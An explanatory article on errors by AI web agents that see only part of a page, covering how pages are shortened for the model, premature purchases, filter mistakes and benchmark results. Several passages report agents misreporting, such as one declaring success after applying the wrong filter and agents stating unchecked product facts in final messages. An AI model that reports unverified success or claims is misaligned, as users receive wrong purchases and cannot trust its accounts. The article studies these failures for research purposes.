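# Errors of AI web agents that see only part of a page: early purchases, filter mistakes and false reports

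## How a web agent reads a page, acts and reports

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. The person writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has bought something, changed something or found an answer. These agents have improved fast. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Their best agent, running on GPT-4, completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a different and later set of 1,800 tasks. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85%, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 83%. Both companies have released newer models since.

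Agents still buy jackets in the wrong size and tell people that a product has a feature without checking. This is partly because the model receives only a reduced version of one page at each step. The facts it needs for the task may be further down that page, behind a button, or on another page.

### The cycle

A web agent works in a loop. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used research setting in which the user and the agent share a chat window and a browser. At each turn the model receives an *observation*: the user's instruction, the list of open tabs, the current page's content, and an error message if the last action failed. The model reasons about this in text and names an action, such as clicking a particular button. A separate program performs the action, and the model receives the resulting page.

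Anthropic's developer documentation, *Browser use tool*, describes how its model, Claude, uses a browser indirectly, by sending requests to a program that controls it. Claude requests that the program load an address and then read the page. The program returns a line of text for each link, button or text box, with a reference such as "ref_5" that Claude can use to request a click. The reply to a click may confirm only that the click happened, not whether the page changed. Claude can also request several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and the Enter key, but it plans them all from its last view of the page.

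A run on a shopping site can end with a *commit action*, the step that completes the task on the site (such as Buy, Add to cart or Book), and a final message, in which the agent reports to the user. The agent can get one right and the other wrong. In Anthropic's tool, the loop ends when the model replies in text and requests nothing more. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on desktop software for data work, had the model declare DONE or FAIL and stopped it after 15 turns if it had declared neither. In both designs, the model decides that the task is complete. OpenAI advises developers to keep users in control of purchases and to check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's last message.

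### What the model receives

The model can receive a page in three main forms. One is the page's code, which the browser turns into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model (DOM). The DOM has an entry for every element, attribute and piece of text. On a shop page it is long, and much of it concerns layout.

The browser derives a second, shorter tree from the DOM, the *accessibility tree*, so that screen readers can describe a page to people who cannot see it. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in Mozilla's reference for web developers, each object in the tree has a name, a description, a role and a state. A size button on a product page might have the role "radio button", the name "M" and the state "checked". The state matters for shopping because it distinguishes a jacket that comes in M from one that the agent has set to M. Zhou and colleagues note that this tree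 keeps most of the page's structure in a more compact form than the DOM, which is why many agents use it.

The third form is a screenshot, which shows visual details that neither tree conveys. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list overlapping elements, background colours, fonts and the content of images among these details. If a shop shows its colour options as small coloured squares without names, an agent that works from text receives a row of unnamed buttons. According to Anthropic, interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video and some frames from other sites often have no useful entry in the tree.

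An ordinary screenshot leaves out everything outside the *viewport*, the part of the page visible in the window without scrolling. The agents in *Weblica* (2026) receive a 1280 by 720 pixel image and the page's address, but no text version, so they cannot see a specification table lower down until they scroll. Text observations often have the same limit. Zhou and colleagues let researchers restrict all three forms of observation to the viewport so that they fit the model's input. Anthropic's tool returns only visible elements unless Claude asks for the rest, and developers should cap the text at 50,000 characters and note the cut in the output. These ways of shortening a page omit quite different content.

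An agent also loses information as it moves through a task. *WorkArena* (2024) points out that each observation covers only the current view of the page, so an agent needs some form of memory. Designers discard old observations because full ones take up a lot of a model's input. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), Shen, Bai and colleagues kept the observations from the last three steps and a list of all past actions. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark built from several versions of the same websites, the agent keeps only the latest observation and its own earlier responses. If such an agent compares four jackets, it will no longer have the first jacket's specification table when it reaches the fourth, unless it copied the relevant line into one of its responses.

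Researchers describe this situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The shop's true state *s* consists of every product, its properties and stock, the contents of the cart, and the filters in force. An action changes the state. The agent receives only an observation *o* = O(*s*), where O is whatever turns the state of the site into text or an image for the model. Many different states can produce the same observation. For example, two shops can have identical results pages even though the top jacket is waterproof in one and only sheds light rain in the other. An agent can't work out from the results page alone which shop it is in, so it has to take an action that would produce different observations in the two shops, such as opening the product page.

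Chung and colleagues built test sites that recorded two things as the state of each run: where the agent was in the interface, and which properties of which items the site had revealed to it so far. The second record lists what the agent could have known at that point.

Shen and colleagues argue that thinking for longer only reorganises information an agent already has, whereas another action can bring in new information. To test this, they told their agent to pause and think again when it announced that it had finished, and it could then go on acting. Success rose from 23% to at least 28%, while using the same computation for longer reasoning, or for sampling several candidate actions at each step, gained less than 3%. In one run the agent wrote that it had "jumped to a conclusion prematurely", because the page displayed the right address but the task was to change the address. The test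 used one small model and 62 tasks, so a gain of five points amounts to about three tasks. Repeated prompting also sometimes made the agent abandon a correct answer.

### An invented task: the navy jacket

The rest of the discussion uses an invented request and shop. A user asks an agent to buy *a waterproof, hooded jacket in size M, navy, for under $80*.

The request contains five *constraints*, or conditions that the user set. Waterproofing and the hood are *attributes*, which are fixed properties of the product. Size and colour are *options*, which the buyer chooses on the product page. The last constraint is a price limit. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides the instructions in its simulated shop in the same way. The agent can read an attribute but not change it, so if one is wrong it has to find a different jacket. It has to click to set an option, and a suitable jacket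 becomes the wrong purchase if the agent leaves the size selector on L.

| Constraint | Kind | On the results card | In the filter panel | On the product page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | attribute | perhaps a word in the title | a "Waterproof" checkbox | a row in the specification table |
| Hooded | attribute | perhaps visible in the photo | a checkbox, if the shop has one | specification table, further photos |
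| Size M | option | usually nothing | "M": jackets that come in M | size buttons, with the current choice |
| Navy | option | the colour of the default photo | "Blue", which is broader than navy | colour buttons, with the current choice |
| Under $80 | price limit | a price, perhaps for the cheapest version | a price slider | the price after the choice of size and colour |

The card can make a suitable jacket look wrong. A jacket shown in red in its photo and title may also come in navy. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids a shopping agent to reject an item because of such a mismatch, since a button on the product page may offer the colour or size it needs. A jacket can also look right on its card and still be unsuitable. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that choose and book on a user's behalf, and in 46% of its test situations the deciding attribute appears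 only on details pages. In 12%, nothing within the budget qualifies, and the agent should book nothing and tell the user. The invented shop may also have no suitable jacket.

*OpenWebRL* (2026) describes two successful shopping runs, one for brown clogs in a given size and one for a black leather sofa. Over the two runs, the agent applied filters, opened candidate products, selected options and found the purchase control. When a filter or sort order did not work, it opened products directly instead. It returned to the results after finding that a product was unsuitable.

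Three errors can spoil the jacket purchase:

- **Buying too early**, or *premature commit*: the agent presses Buy before it has gathered the evidence for all five constraints.
- **Misreading or misapplying a filter**: the agent takes the remaining results to satisfy a condition that the filter did not impose, for instance by ticking "Blue" and treating everything left as navy.
- **Misreporting**: the final message states something that no observation supports, such as "the jacket is fully waterproof" when the agent never found out.

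Chung and colleagues detect early purchases by comparing a failed run and a successful run of the same task at the last state the two share. They count a premature commit if the agent buys at that point in the failed run but keeps looking in the successful one. This method catches only purchases that turned out wrong, so it misses an agent that makes the same mistake of buying without checking but happens to get a waterproof jacket.

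An agent can take all the right actions and still report the wrong result. *WebXSkill* (2026), a study of agents that reuse learned routines, found through manual inspection of failed runs that the most common failure was a wrong final answer after the agent had completed the workflow correctly.

### Three causes of the same mistake

Suppose the agent buys a navy jacket in M for $74, but the jacket is only water-repellent, which in this shop means it keeps out drizzle. The user has the wrong jacket and cannot tell why. At least three different sequences of events could have led to this purchase.

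In one case, the fact was *cut from the view*. The agent had opened a product page containing the row "Water-repellent", but the program that prepares observations dropped that row before the text reached the model. This case can sensibly include a row that the model received but the program discarded several steps before the purchase. The case is somewhat different if the agent receives a notice of the cut, because an agent that ignores the notice has made a choice of its own. In Anthropic's design, the output includes a notice that it stops at the limit, so that Claude can request a smaller part of the page.

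In other cases, the agent *never opened or scrolled to* the fact. The fact was under a closed "Details" tab or below the visible part of the page, or the agent bought straight from the results. An available action would have revealed it, but the agent did not take it. *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark of personalised shopping on the open web, reports that agents frequently stopped exploring before they reached product pages, although they were instructed to return links to products.

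In the remaining history, the agent *saw the fact and misread it*. The observation included "water-repellent", which the agent took to mean waterproof. *AgenticShop* describes a similar case, in which an agent recorded the wrong price because nearby alternatives distracted it.

Telling these errors apart requires a record of what the model received at each step. A video of the browser is not enough, because it may show the specification table even when the model's text ended above it. The distinction matters because the errors need different fixes. Showing more of each page helps only if the agent opens the page, and more browsing will not correct an agent's confusion between two words.

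In the first two histories, the bad purchase happens because the agent lacks a fact and goes ahead anyway. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, describes web agents that fill in missing information, or apply a general assumption as if it always held, instead of relying on what the page shows. An agent missing the same fact could have looked further or told the user that it could not confirm the waterproofing.

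Published classifications divide these errors differently, which makes their counts hard to combine. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates insufficient context from "context miss", which covers both an agent that claims information is missing when it is there and one that reaches a confident conclusion without citing any support. The second kind can happen when the fact was never in view, so this one label can apply to all three histories of the jacket. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes observational failures, where the agent works from an incomplete or inconsistent version of the page, from decision failures, where it chooses wrongly despite having enough information. (It adds two more types, for picking the wrong element on the page and for actions that do not go through.) An agent that never opened the "Details" tab fits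 neither description well, because its own decision left it with insufficient information.

Elnaffar and Rashidi also ran an experiment that helps assess how much the page itself contributes to agents' failures. They built two versions of a shop with the same products, prices and stock. The second had clearer labels on its controls, product data in a form that programs can read, and extra pages of evidence about the products. Three models made a total of 150 runs on each version, and fully succeeded in 134 runs on the clearer version and 74 on the ordinary one. Because all the changes were made together, it is unclear which of them helped, and the models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) are now old. The gains also varied by task. Full success at extracting product details rose from 23% to 100%. On the task most like the jacket purchase, choosing a product under several constraints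 at once, it rose from 60% to 77%, but with only thirty runs on each version, that difference could be chance.

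## How pages are shortened before the model sees them

*Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports an average of 2,473 DOM elements per page in a set of recorded tasks on 137 real websites, so the programs that prepare observations have a lot to cut. How a program makes the cut determines which of the jacket's constraints is at risk.

### Shortening the current page

With viewport screenshots, the first screen of the invented shop's product page shows the photo, the price, and the size and colour buttons, so the agent can check navy, M and the price limit. It can't check waterproofing, which is listed in the specification table further down. If the agent scrolls to that table, the new screenshot no longer shows which size and colour it has selected.

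Visible-only filtering limits the accessibility tree to what a screenshot of the window would show. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) does this only for long pages. When the tree is small, the agent receives all of it and has no scroll action; when it is large, the agent receives only the visible part and can scroll. Dihan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from a flattened tree whether a page can be scrolled. A screenshot may show a table cut off at the edge of the window, but a list of visible elements gives no such sign.

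They also found that the standard tree leaves out alert boxes, and they added them. On a shop's page, an alert box could be the only place where the agent would learn that size M has sold out.

With a character limit, the program writes the page out as text and stops at a fixed length, so what the model sees depends on the order of the text and not on the window. The cut removes the end of the text, which on a product page often includes specifications and reviews. In *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026), small models shopping in WebShop, the simulated shop introduced earlier, receive at most 6,000 characters of the current page. Anthropic suggests a cap of 50,000, and *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the same figure for a commercial browser agent run by a company Vardanyan founded.

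Most product descriptions would fit within even the lower limit. For *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) filled four test shops with 4,421 product offers taken from real shops. The median description has 573 characters and nine in ten have fewer than 2,542, but the longest has more than 14,000. Menus, reviews and related products also count towards the limit if they come first. A 6,000-character cut may therefore be harmless for most products but remove a decisive detail for a few, a problem that is easy to miss in testing.

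Some programs remove elements that seem to carry no information. Many elements in a tree are unnamed containers that only group other elements. Removing them saves space but can also flatten the groupings on a results page. Kwon and Lee give the example of a product grid that reaches the model as a heading, a link, an image and a price, then another heading, link and image, with no marker where one product ends. The word "Waterproof" might appear between the names of two jackets. In the original page, a container ties it to one of them, but in the flattened text it could belong to either, so the model can attach it to the wrong jacket even though no word is missing.

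Other programs choose what to keep according to the task. Kwon and Lee describe an earlier method, Prune4Web, in which a language model writes a small program that filters the page by keywords. If the task is to find a waterproof jacket, a filter for "waterproof" could drop a row reading "Water-repellent", which would have shown that the jacket doesn't qualify.

Vardanyan instead sends the full tree to a small, cheap model, which picks the parts that the main model should see. The small model is instructed to keep every button, form and menu and to cut repetitive lists to their first five items. On a results page with fifty jackets, the main model may see only five. On a product page, these rules keep the Buy button, but the specification table is plain text, so it is included only if the small model selects it as relevant.

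### What remains of earlier pages

In Liao and Liang's setup, the prompt keeps only the first 300 characters of a page once the agent leaves it. More than three quarters of the descriptions in WebMall are longer than that. The prompt may still include the name of a jacket the agent viewed earlier, but probably not its specifications. The agent can't keep these details by writing them in its reasoning, because the setup deletes earlier reasoning too. Liao and Liang delete it because they replace single actions in recorded runs, and old reasoning could contradict the new action.

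Most designs let the model keep notes. Dihan and colleagues have it summarise each page, and later steps receive the most recent summaries along with the reasoning and actions. Vardanyan's agent attaches a short note to each action. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, use a separate prompt to compare the page before and after each action and record important details. They warn the model that it will not see the old page text again.

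Notes can preserve a fact from anywhere on the page, but only if the model identifies it as important at the time. Suppose the note on the first jacket reads "navy, hooded, M available, $74". The note is accurate, but three pages later it doesn't show whether the agent checked the waterproofing and found it satisfactory, or never checked. The agent would have to reopen the page to find out.

### Marked and silent cuts

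A cut is *silent* if the model receives nothing to indicate that text is missing, and *marked* if it includes a notice.

Liao and Liang describe a 6,000-character limit but don't mention telling the model when a page has been cut. Zhang and colleagues tell the agent at every step that it sees only the part of the tree in the current window, and advise it to scroll. This reminder appears whether or not the page continues. The scroll action in Dihan and colleagues' system is more informative because it is available only when the page is long.

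Vardanyan marks the omitted part of the page with a line such as "refs 1001-5000 trimmed", where the numbers refer to page elements. The agent can then request any range of the missing elements. Kwon and Lee replace each omitted part with a short description of its purpose and give the agent an action, *view_all*, that restores the full text.

The difference matters for the jacket. Suppose the text of its product page is 9,000 characters long. The name, the $74 price, the size and colour buttons and the Buy button come first, followed by a description that mentions a hood and calls the jacket "ready for wet weather", and then many reviews. The specification table begins at character 7,500, and its second row reads "Water-repellent".

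If the program cuts the page at 6,000 characters without marking the cut, the model receives support for four of the five constraints and only the vague phrase "ready for wet weather" for the fifth, waterproofing. It has no sign that a table exists, and scrolling would not help because this program always sends the start of the page. The agent could still act well by treating waterproofing as unconfirmed and looking for another jacket, but it would have to notice that the phrase does not establish that the jacket is waterproof.

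If the same cut is marked, the model also learns that 3,000 characters are missing. It can request them, read "Water-repellent" and return to the results. A limit of 50,000 characters would avoid the problem on this page.

Agents use these ways of recovering text. In Vardanyan's test, the agent with trimmed pages made 34% more tool calls, which Vardanyan attributes to occasional requests for missing content. Kwon and Lee's agent used *view_all* in 38% of tasks. Neither result shows how much the notice helps, because neither study compared pages trimmed the same way with and without a notice.

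### How much of the failure the view explains

If missing content caused most errors, agents with fuller views should do clearly better. WebMall offers a direct comparison. Its 91 tasks ask an agent to find products across the four shops, compare prices, and fill carts or check out. Peeters and colleagues ran each model with four kinds of input: the accessibility tree, the tree plus a scratchpad for notes ("memory"), the tree plus a viewport screenshot, and the screenshot alone. A search task counted as complete only if the agent returned every correct product and no wrong ones. These are the completion rates for GPT-5.4, in per cent:

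| Task group | Tree | Tree and memory | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product | 69 | 65 | 52 | 64 |
| Cheapest product | 54 | 63 | 43 | 37 |
| Vague requirements | 64 | 55 | 51 | 36 |
| Cart and checkout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Search through to purchase | 63 | 75 | 75 | 25 |

The screenshot-only agent did worse than the tree-only agent in every group, and much worse when it had to compare prices or interpret a vague request. This fits the idea that a narrow view causes errors. However, adding a screenshot to the tree lowered completion in all three search groups even though it removed no information, so extra input evidently can hurt performance too.

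The screenshot-only agents also had trouble clicking, which can make an agent fail however much of the page it sees. They had to refer to elements by identifiers from the tree, which they could not see. With only screenshots, the second model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, completed no tasks in four of the five groups, and the records show it repeatedly clicking elements that were invisible or no longer there.

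Memory helped GPT-5.4 find the cheapest product, which required keeping track of prices across shops, but it lowered completion in the other two search groups. For Qwen, memory raised completion on specific products from 52% to 69%. Peeters and colleagues attribute this to Qwen visiting more pages before it reached the right one, which gave it more to keep track of. Some of these differences are based on very few tasks. The last row of the table covers eight tasks, so the rise from 63% to 75% represents one more success.

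Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, found an even wider gap between text and screenshots. In 519 tasks on normally working copies of seven websites, agents that saw only screenshots had pass rates 21 to 51 percentage points lower than text-based agents running on the same three models. But the two groups also ran in different software, so the gap cannot be attributed only to what the agents saw.

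Comparisons between finished agents, such as those that receive a screenshot of the full page and those limited to the viewport, are even harder to interpret. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), people judged six agents on 300 tasks on live websites for the benchmark Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. The other four agents, including the previous version of Anthropic's agent, succeeded on between 28% and 31%.

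These agents differ in their models and in the actions they can take. Operator, for instance, can use the browser's find command, which can reach text outside the window. Even if full-page screenshots help, an agent that has them could score no better than a viewport-only agent with a stronger model. To isolate the effect of the screenshots, a study would have to run one agent on the same tasks with both kinds.

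Kwon and Lee come closer to such a test for text. In their system, a small trained model divides the accessibility tree into regions that each serve one purpose, such as a set of filters or a single product card. Another small model describes each region. The agent's own model then reads the descriptions and selects the regions it needs. It receives those regions in full and only the purpose of each of the others. On later steps, the system updates this view with any changes to the page.

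In tests on WebArena's 812 tasks with four models, the system shortened the average observation by 43%, from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text). Success rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, but with two older agent designs it changed by less than one point in either direction.

A smaller experiment separated the effects of grouping and shortening. On 165 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded 48.5% of the time with the ordinary tree and 50.3% when the page was grouped into regions but not shortened. Shortening the page by picking out individual elements gave 46.1%, and shortening it by region gave 53.9%. The two shortened versions were similar in length (about 4,000 and 3,800 tokens), so the 13-task difference between them came from what the program kept and how it arranged it. Element-by-element shortening succeeded on only four fewer tasks than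 the ordinary tree, which is weak evidence that this kind of shortening does harm.

Kwon and Lee also traced the causes of 50 failed runs, some of which had more than one cause. In 10% of the runs, the agent's model failed to select a region it needed. Errors in dividing the page contributed to 2%, and errors in describing it to another 2%. The agent's choice of action contributed to 90%. The shortened view therefore played a part in at most seven of the 50 failures. The sample is small, the researchers were judging their own system, and few WebArena tasks resemble the jacket purchase. A system that cuts text without telling the model, and gives it no way to recover that text, could well do worse.

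An agent can reach the right page and still fail to find the fact on it. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) set 100 tasks in which an agent had to reach a page and then extract an answer. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro navigated successfully in 43% of tasks but completed the whole task in only 21%. For Claude 4.5, the figures were 34% and 16%. Both models are now old, and the results do not show whether the missed answers were outside the agent's view or visible but misread.

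### Why designers still shorten pages

Full pages are expensive, particularly if the agent keeps them. Vardanyan calculates that an agent that keeps a 10,000-token page from each of 20 actions will accumulate over 200,000 tokens. In a test on a long task, trimming cut the main model's input from about 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. Total cost fell by 57%, even though trimming added calls. The comparison covers only cost and the number of calls, so it doesn't show whether the agent made more mistakes with trimmed pages.

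A smaller view can also lead to more steps. In WebMall, the GPT-5.4 agent with only screenshots took an average of 31 steps per task, compared with 25 with the tree. It still cost less, at $0.34 per task compared with $0.40, but it completed fewer tasks.

The other argument for short observations is that long pages distract the model. Kwon and Lee's agents did somewhat better with less text, which supports this. Part of their reasoning is that most of a page is irrelevant to the task, since people in the recorded tasks took a median of six actions on a page with thousands of elements.

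For shopping, that count leaves out text that a buyer never clicks but needs in order to decide, such as a table row that reads "Water-repellent". A program that judged relevance by clicks would keep the size buttons and the Buy button and discard the specification table. Kwon and Lee's own system selects regions by their purpose, so it can keep a table that the agent only needs to read.

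## Filters that are wrong, missing or never took effect

A shop may list hundreds of jackets, too many for an agent to open one by one. Filters shorten the list, but a mistake with one affects everything the agent does afterwards. A filter set too narrowly can hide a suitable jacket. If a filter never takes effect, the agent may assume that every jacket on the page meets a condition that the shop hasn't applied.

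### The five steps of a filter

In the invented shop, an agent limits the results to jackets under $80 as follows:

1. It finds the price control in the filter panel.
2. It sets the upper limit to $80.
3. It applies the limit by pressing "Go".
4. It waits for the page to load the new results.
5. It confirms that the limit is in force, for instance by reading the label "Under $80" above the results.

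In some shops, ticking a box updates the results at once, so there is no separate "Go" button.

Agents often fail to apply a filter because they never look for the control and type the whole request into the search box instead. A search box mostly matches words, so "waterproof hooded jacket navy M under $80" can bring up a $95 jacket whose description contains most of those words. In four shopping tasks shown in *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent typed in conditions that only the filter and sort controls could impose, and got irrelevant results. When a very specific query found nothing, the agents tested in the paper often failed to try a broader one.

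The weaker agents that Xue and colleagues tested had the same habit. Asked to find the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitor of 27 to 32 inches with a 4K IPS screen, three agents each typed a single loose query. *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that span several pages or sites, reports that agents still overuse search boxes and often get irrelevant or overly broad results.

An agent can also mistake another part of the page for the filter control. Chung and colleagues give an example from WebStep, their set of ten test sites. On a site modelled on GitHub, a small Microsoft agent called Fara-7B had to search for "api", filter the projects by the programming language TypeScript, sort them by forks (copies made by other developers) and star the top one. It clicked a "TypeScript" label in one project's listing instead of the option in the language menu. It then went back, sorted the unfiltered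 list, starred the first project and declared success. The sorting and starring worked, so nothing in the later steps exposed the mistake. In the jacket shop, an agent would make the same mistake if it clicked the word "Navy" on a product card and then treated all the results as navy.

Sometimes the agent can see the right control but can't refer to it. Some agents in DeepShop work from screenshots on which software has drawn numbered boxes around the clickable elements, and they click an element by naming its number. In one run, the software failed to box the customer-rating control properly, so the agent couldn't choose a rating. The software also split the sort button into two boxes.

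At the second step, the agent has found the control but can't set it, or sets it to the wrong value. One DeepShop task called for cameras priced from $100 to $300. The shop used a price slider, and the agent had no action for dragging. It clicked "Go" without moving the slider, so the results stayed unfiltered. Some newer agents don't have this limit. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) connected coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to a browser and gave them actions for dragging.

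An agent that can move a control may still set it to the wrong value. Xue and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator, asked to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, set the range to 2001 to 2012. In another task, it failed to set a time slider for flights arriving between 8 and 11 p.m.

In a case from WebArena-Pro, an agent had to build a table of product ratings for the category "Electronics" in Metabase, a program for analysing business data. It filtered by "Gadget", which is close in meaning but a different category in the data. Checking only whether the results had changed would not have caught this mistake, because the wrong filter changes them too. The agent needed to compare the filter's value with the instruction.

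The third step fails if the agent sets a value but does not apply it. Suppose it types 80 into the jacket shop's price box and never presses "Go". The number stays visible in the panel, so a screenshot looks right, but the results still include jackets over $80.

The fourth step goes wrong when the agent acts on a page that is still changing. Suppose it plans two clicks from one view, first on "Waterproof" and then on "M". After the first click the page reloads, the size list moves down, and the second click lands on "S". *OpenWebRL* reports that filter and clicking errors are more likely when an agent takes several actions before seeing the page again. Test software can hide this problem. Chung and colleagues' program pauses after every action to let the page finish loading before the next screenshot.

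Checking at the fifth step can catch most of these errors. When Operator was asked to list men's black blazers in size M on the website of Uniqlo, a clothing chain, it clicked blue by mistake, noticed, and corrected the colour. Without such a check, an agent may continue with the wrong results or repeat the action. Lyu and colleagues found that agents tend to click the same unresponsive element several times. If a checkbox is just slow to respond, a second click would remove the filter.

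A partial view makes it harder to check whether a filter took effect. If the agent has scrolled down to reach the price control, the label that lists the active filters may be above the visible part of the page. An unchanged list of results is weak evidence that the filter failed, since every jacket on the first page may already have cost less than $80.

### How much of the failure comes from filters

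The best-known figure comes from Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 benchmark by Xue and colleagues with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. When the researchers checked 650 tasks from an older collection, 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They kept or rewrote 191 of those, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. A person needs at most five steps for 83 tasks and eleven or more for 74. Each run started on the relevant website, and the agents had instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

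Xue and colleagues sorted the errors of Operator, the strongest of the six agents they tested. Filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% and navigation errors 19.6%. Filter and sorting errors included using the wrong filter or sort order, and failing to use either when the task required it. Operator had particular trouble with numerical and date ranges, either overlooking them or setting the wrong limits.

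Operator failed about 116 of the 300 tasks. If each failed run counted as one error, filter and sorting errors spoiled about 67 runs, or 22% of all tasks. Operator used filters better than the other five agents, which relied more on broad searches. It avoided many of the others' mistakes, and most of its remaining errors involved filters. The share of filter errors also depends on the tasks, many of which ask for a filtered list, such as boys' infant pyjamas below $40.

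DeepShop, also from 2025, tests filters more directly, although its categories need careful interpretation. Lyu and colleagues started with 50 shopping requests from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o write new ones for other kinds of product. GPT-4o then made the requests harder over five rounds, each time adding a product attribute, a filter condition or a sort order. The final benchmark has 150 requests, 30 each for books, electronics, home goods, fashion and sports. It scores attributes, filters and sorting separately, and a run succeeds only if it satisfies every one of these that the request includes.

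The four web agents tested on DeepShop, all running on GPT-4o with at most 15 steps, met the filter conditions in 10% to 38% of cases. The best overall success rate was 32%. The filter scores depend on more than using a filter panel, because the conditions include free returns and a one-year warranty, which an agent may have to confirm on the product page. DeepShop counts a price range as an attribute, not a filter condition.

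Newer agents do better on Online-Mind2Web overall. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72.3% success rate for the largest version of its agent, ahead of the larger commercial agents on the benchmark's leaderboard as of May 2026. Operator had 61% a year earlier, but the comparison is rough because live websites change. Success still fell as runs grew longer.

*OpenWebRL* gives a more recent breakdown of errors on the same benchmark, based on 100 failed runs. The largest group came from the websites themselves, through loading failures, blocked access and tests meant to keep out bots. Only 13% were errors in locating or operating something on the page, including failures to notice that a filter had not taken effect. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 58% for filter errors, because the agents ran without a service that helps them avoid bot detection,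 which raised the share of blocked runs. A correctly operated filter with the wrong value may also be counted in another group.

WebStep gives the clearest recent evidence, because its sites record every filter an agent uses. Chung and colleagues worked out a shortest solution for each task. When that solution included a filter or sort control, they checked whether the agent used one at least once. They also checked whether the last item the agent opened before completing the task was the right one. In this table, "list tasks" need searching, filtering or sorting but no facts from a detail page. All figures are percentages.

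| Agent | Used a filter when the shortest solution did, all sites | The same, shopping site only | Found the right item, list tasks | Found the right item, shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 21 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 21 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87 | 35 | 90 | 71 |
| Fara-7B | 71 | 71 | 73 | 48 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77 | 56 | 61 | 20 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 94 | 85 | 65 | 13 |

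The two strongest agents almost always found the right item when searching, filtering and sorting were enough, but the small agents did not. GUI-Owl used filters more often than any other agent but found fewer right items than most. Among its failed runs that first departed from a successful run by taking a wrong step, that step was a filter in 31% of cases. For most agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item.

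On the shopping site, Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly skipped the filters and still found nearly every product, possibly because searches returned few results. In one published run, a search returned only three products, so the agent could open all of them. Skipping filters would be riskier in a shop with hundreds of jackets. On the housing site, GPT-5.4 used filters less often than Claude (84% against 100%) and found the right property less often (70% against 83%), though other differences between the agents could explain its lower success rate.

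WebStep is also easier to operate than many live shops. Its developers tested that every control responded to clicks and that nothing covered it. The tests don't include dragging, so they leave out the kind of slider that the DeepShop agent couldn't operate. The high scores show that strong agents can choose and set ordinary filters, but they are little evidence of how well agents handle awkward ones.

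On more varied software, other problems now seem at least as important. WebArena-Pro has 300 tasks on 20 copies or imitations of well-known web applications. The best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3%. Kerboua and colleagues also tested a simpler agent design with eight model set-ups. Of its 1,683 failed runs, 52% reached the 50-step limit. These failures included the "Gadget" filter and flights chosen without meeting the required price, date or currency, but Kerboua and colleagues do not count such errors separately.

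The coding agents more often failed by leaving the work unfinished than by running out of steps, which happened in only 15% of their 633 failures. One agent gathered the details for a sales order and filled it in, but reached the step limit before saving it.

### Whether a wrong filter matters if the product is right

Suppose an agent limits the jacket search to under $75 instead of under $80 and buys a $72 jacket. The run would fail under Online-Mind2Web's scoring rules, even though the jacket meets all five constraints.

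The benchmark uses a language model as a judge, with instructions that Xue and colleagues wrote. If a task gives a range of prices, years or bedrooms, the filter must match it exactly. A filter of under $25 fails when the request is under $50, and so does $0 to $200 when the request is $25 to $200. A filter for two or more beds fails if the task says exactly two. If the task uses words such as "cheapest" or "newest", the agent must use the site's sort function. The agent also fails if it types all the requirements into the search box when the judge thinks it should have used a filter.

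There are two exceptions. If the page already shows every available item, the agent may skip the filter as long as it selects items that meet the requirements. If correctly set filters return nothing, the run can still succeed. These rules remain in use. *FocusMem* (2026), a study of memory in agents that operate screens, reproduces them from the benchmark's official judge. The version that Xue and colleagues wrote for other benchmarks keeps the exact-match rule but omits both exceptions.

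Xue and colleagues justify the rule on searches by pointing out that a search cannot guarantee that all results meet the requirements. This is a good reason when the user wants a list. If the task is to show all cars from 2004 to 2012, a list that includes 2001 cars is wrong. A live shop's stock also changes, so the judge can't compare the agent's choice with a fixed answer. A screenshot often shows the filter settings, but it doesn't show the details of every excluded product.

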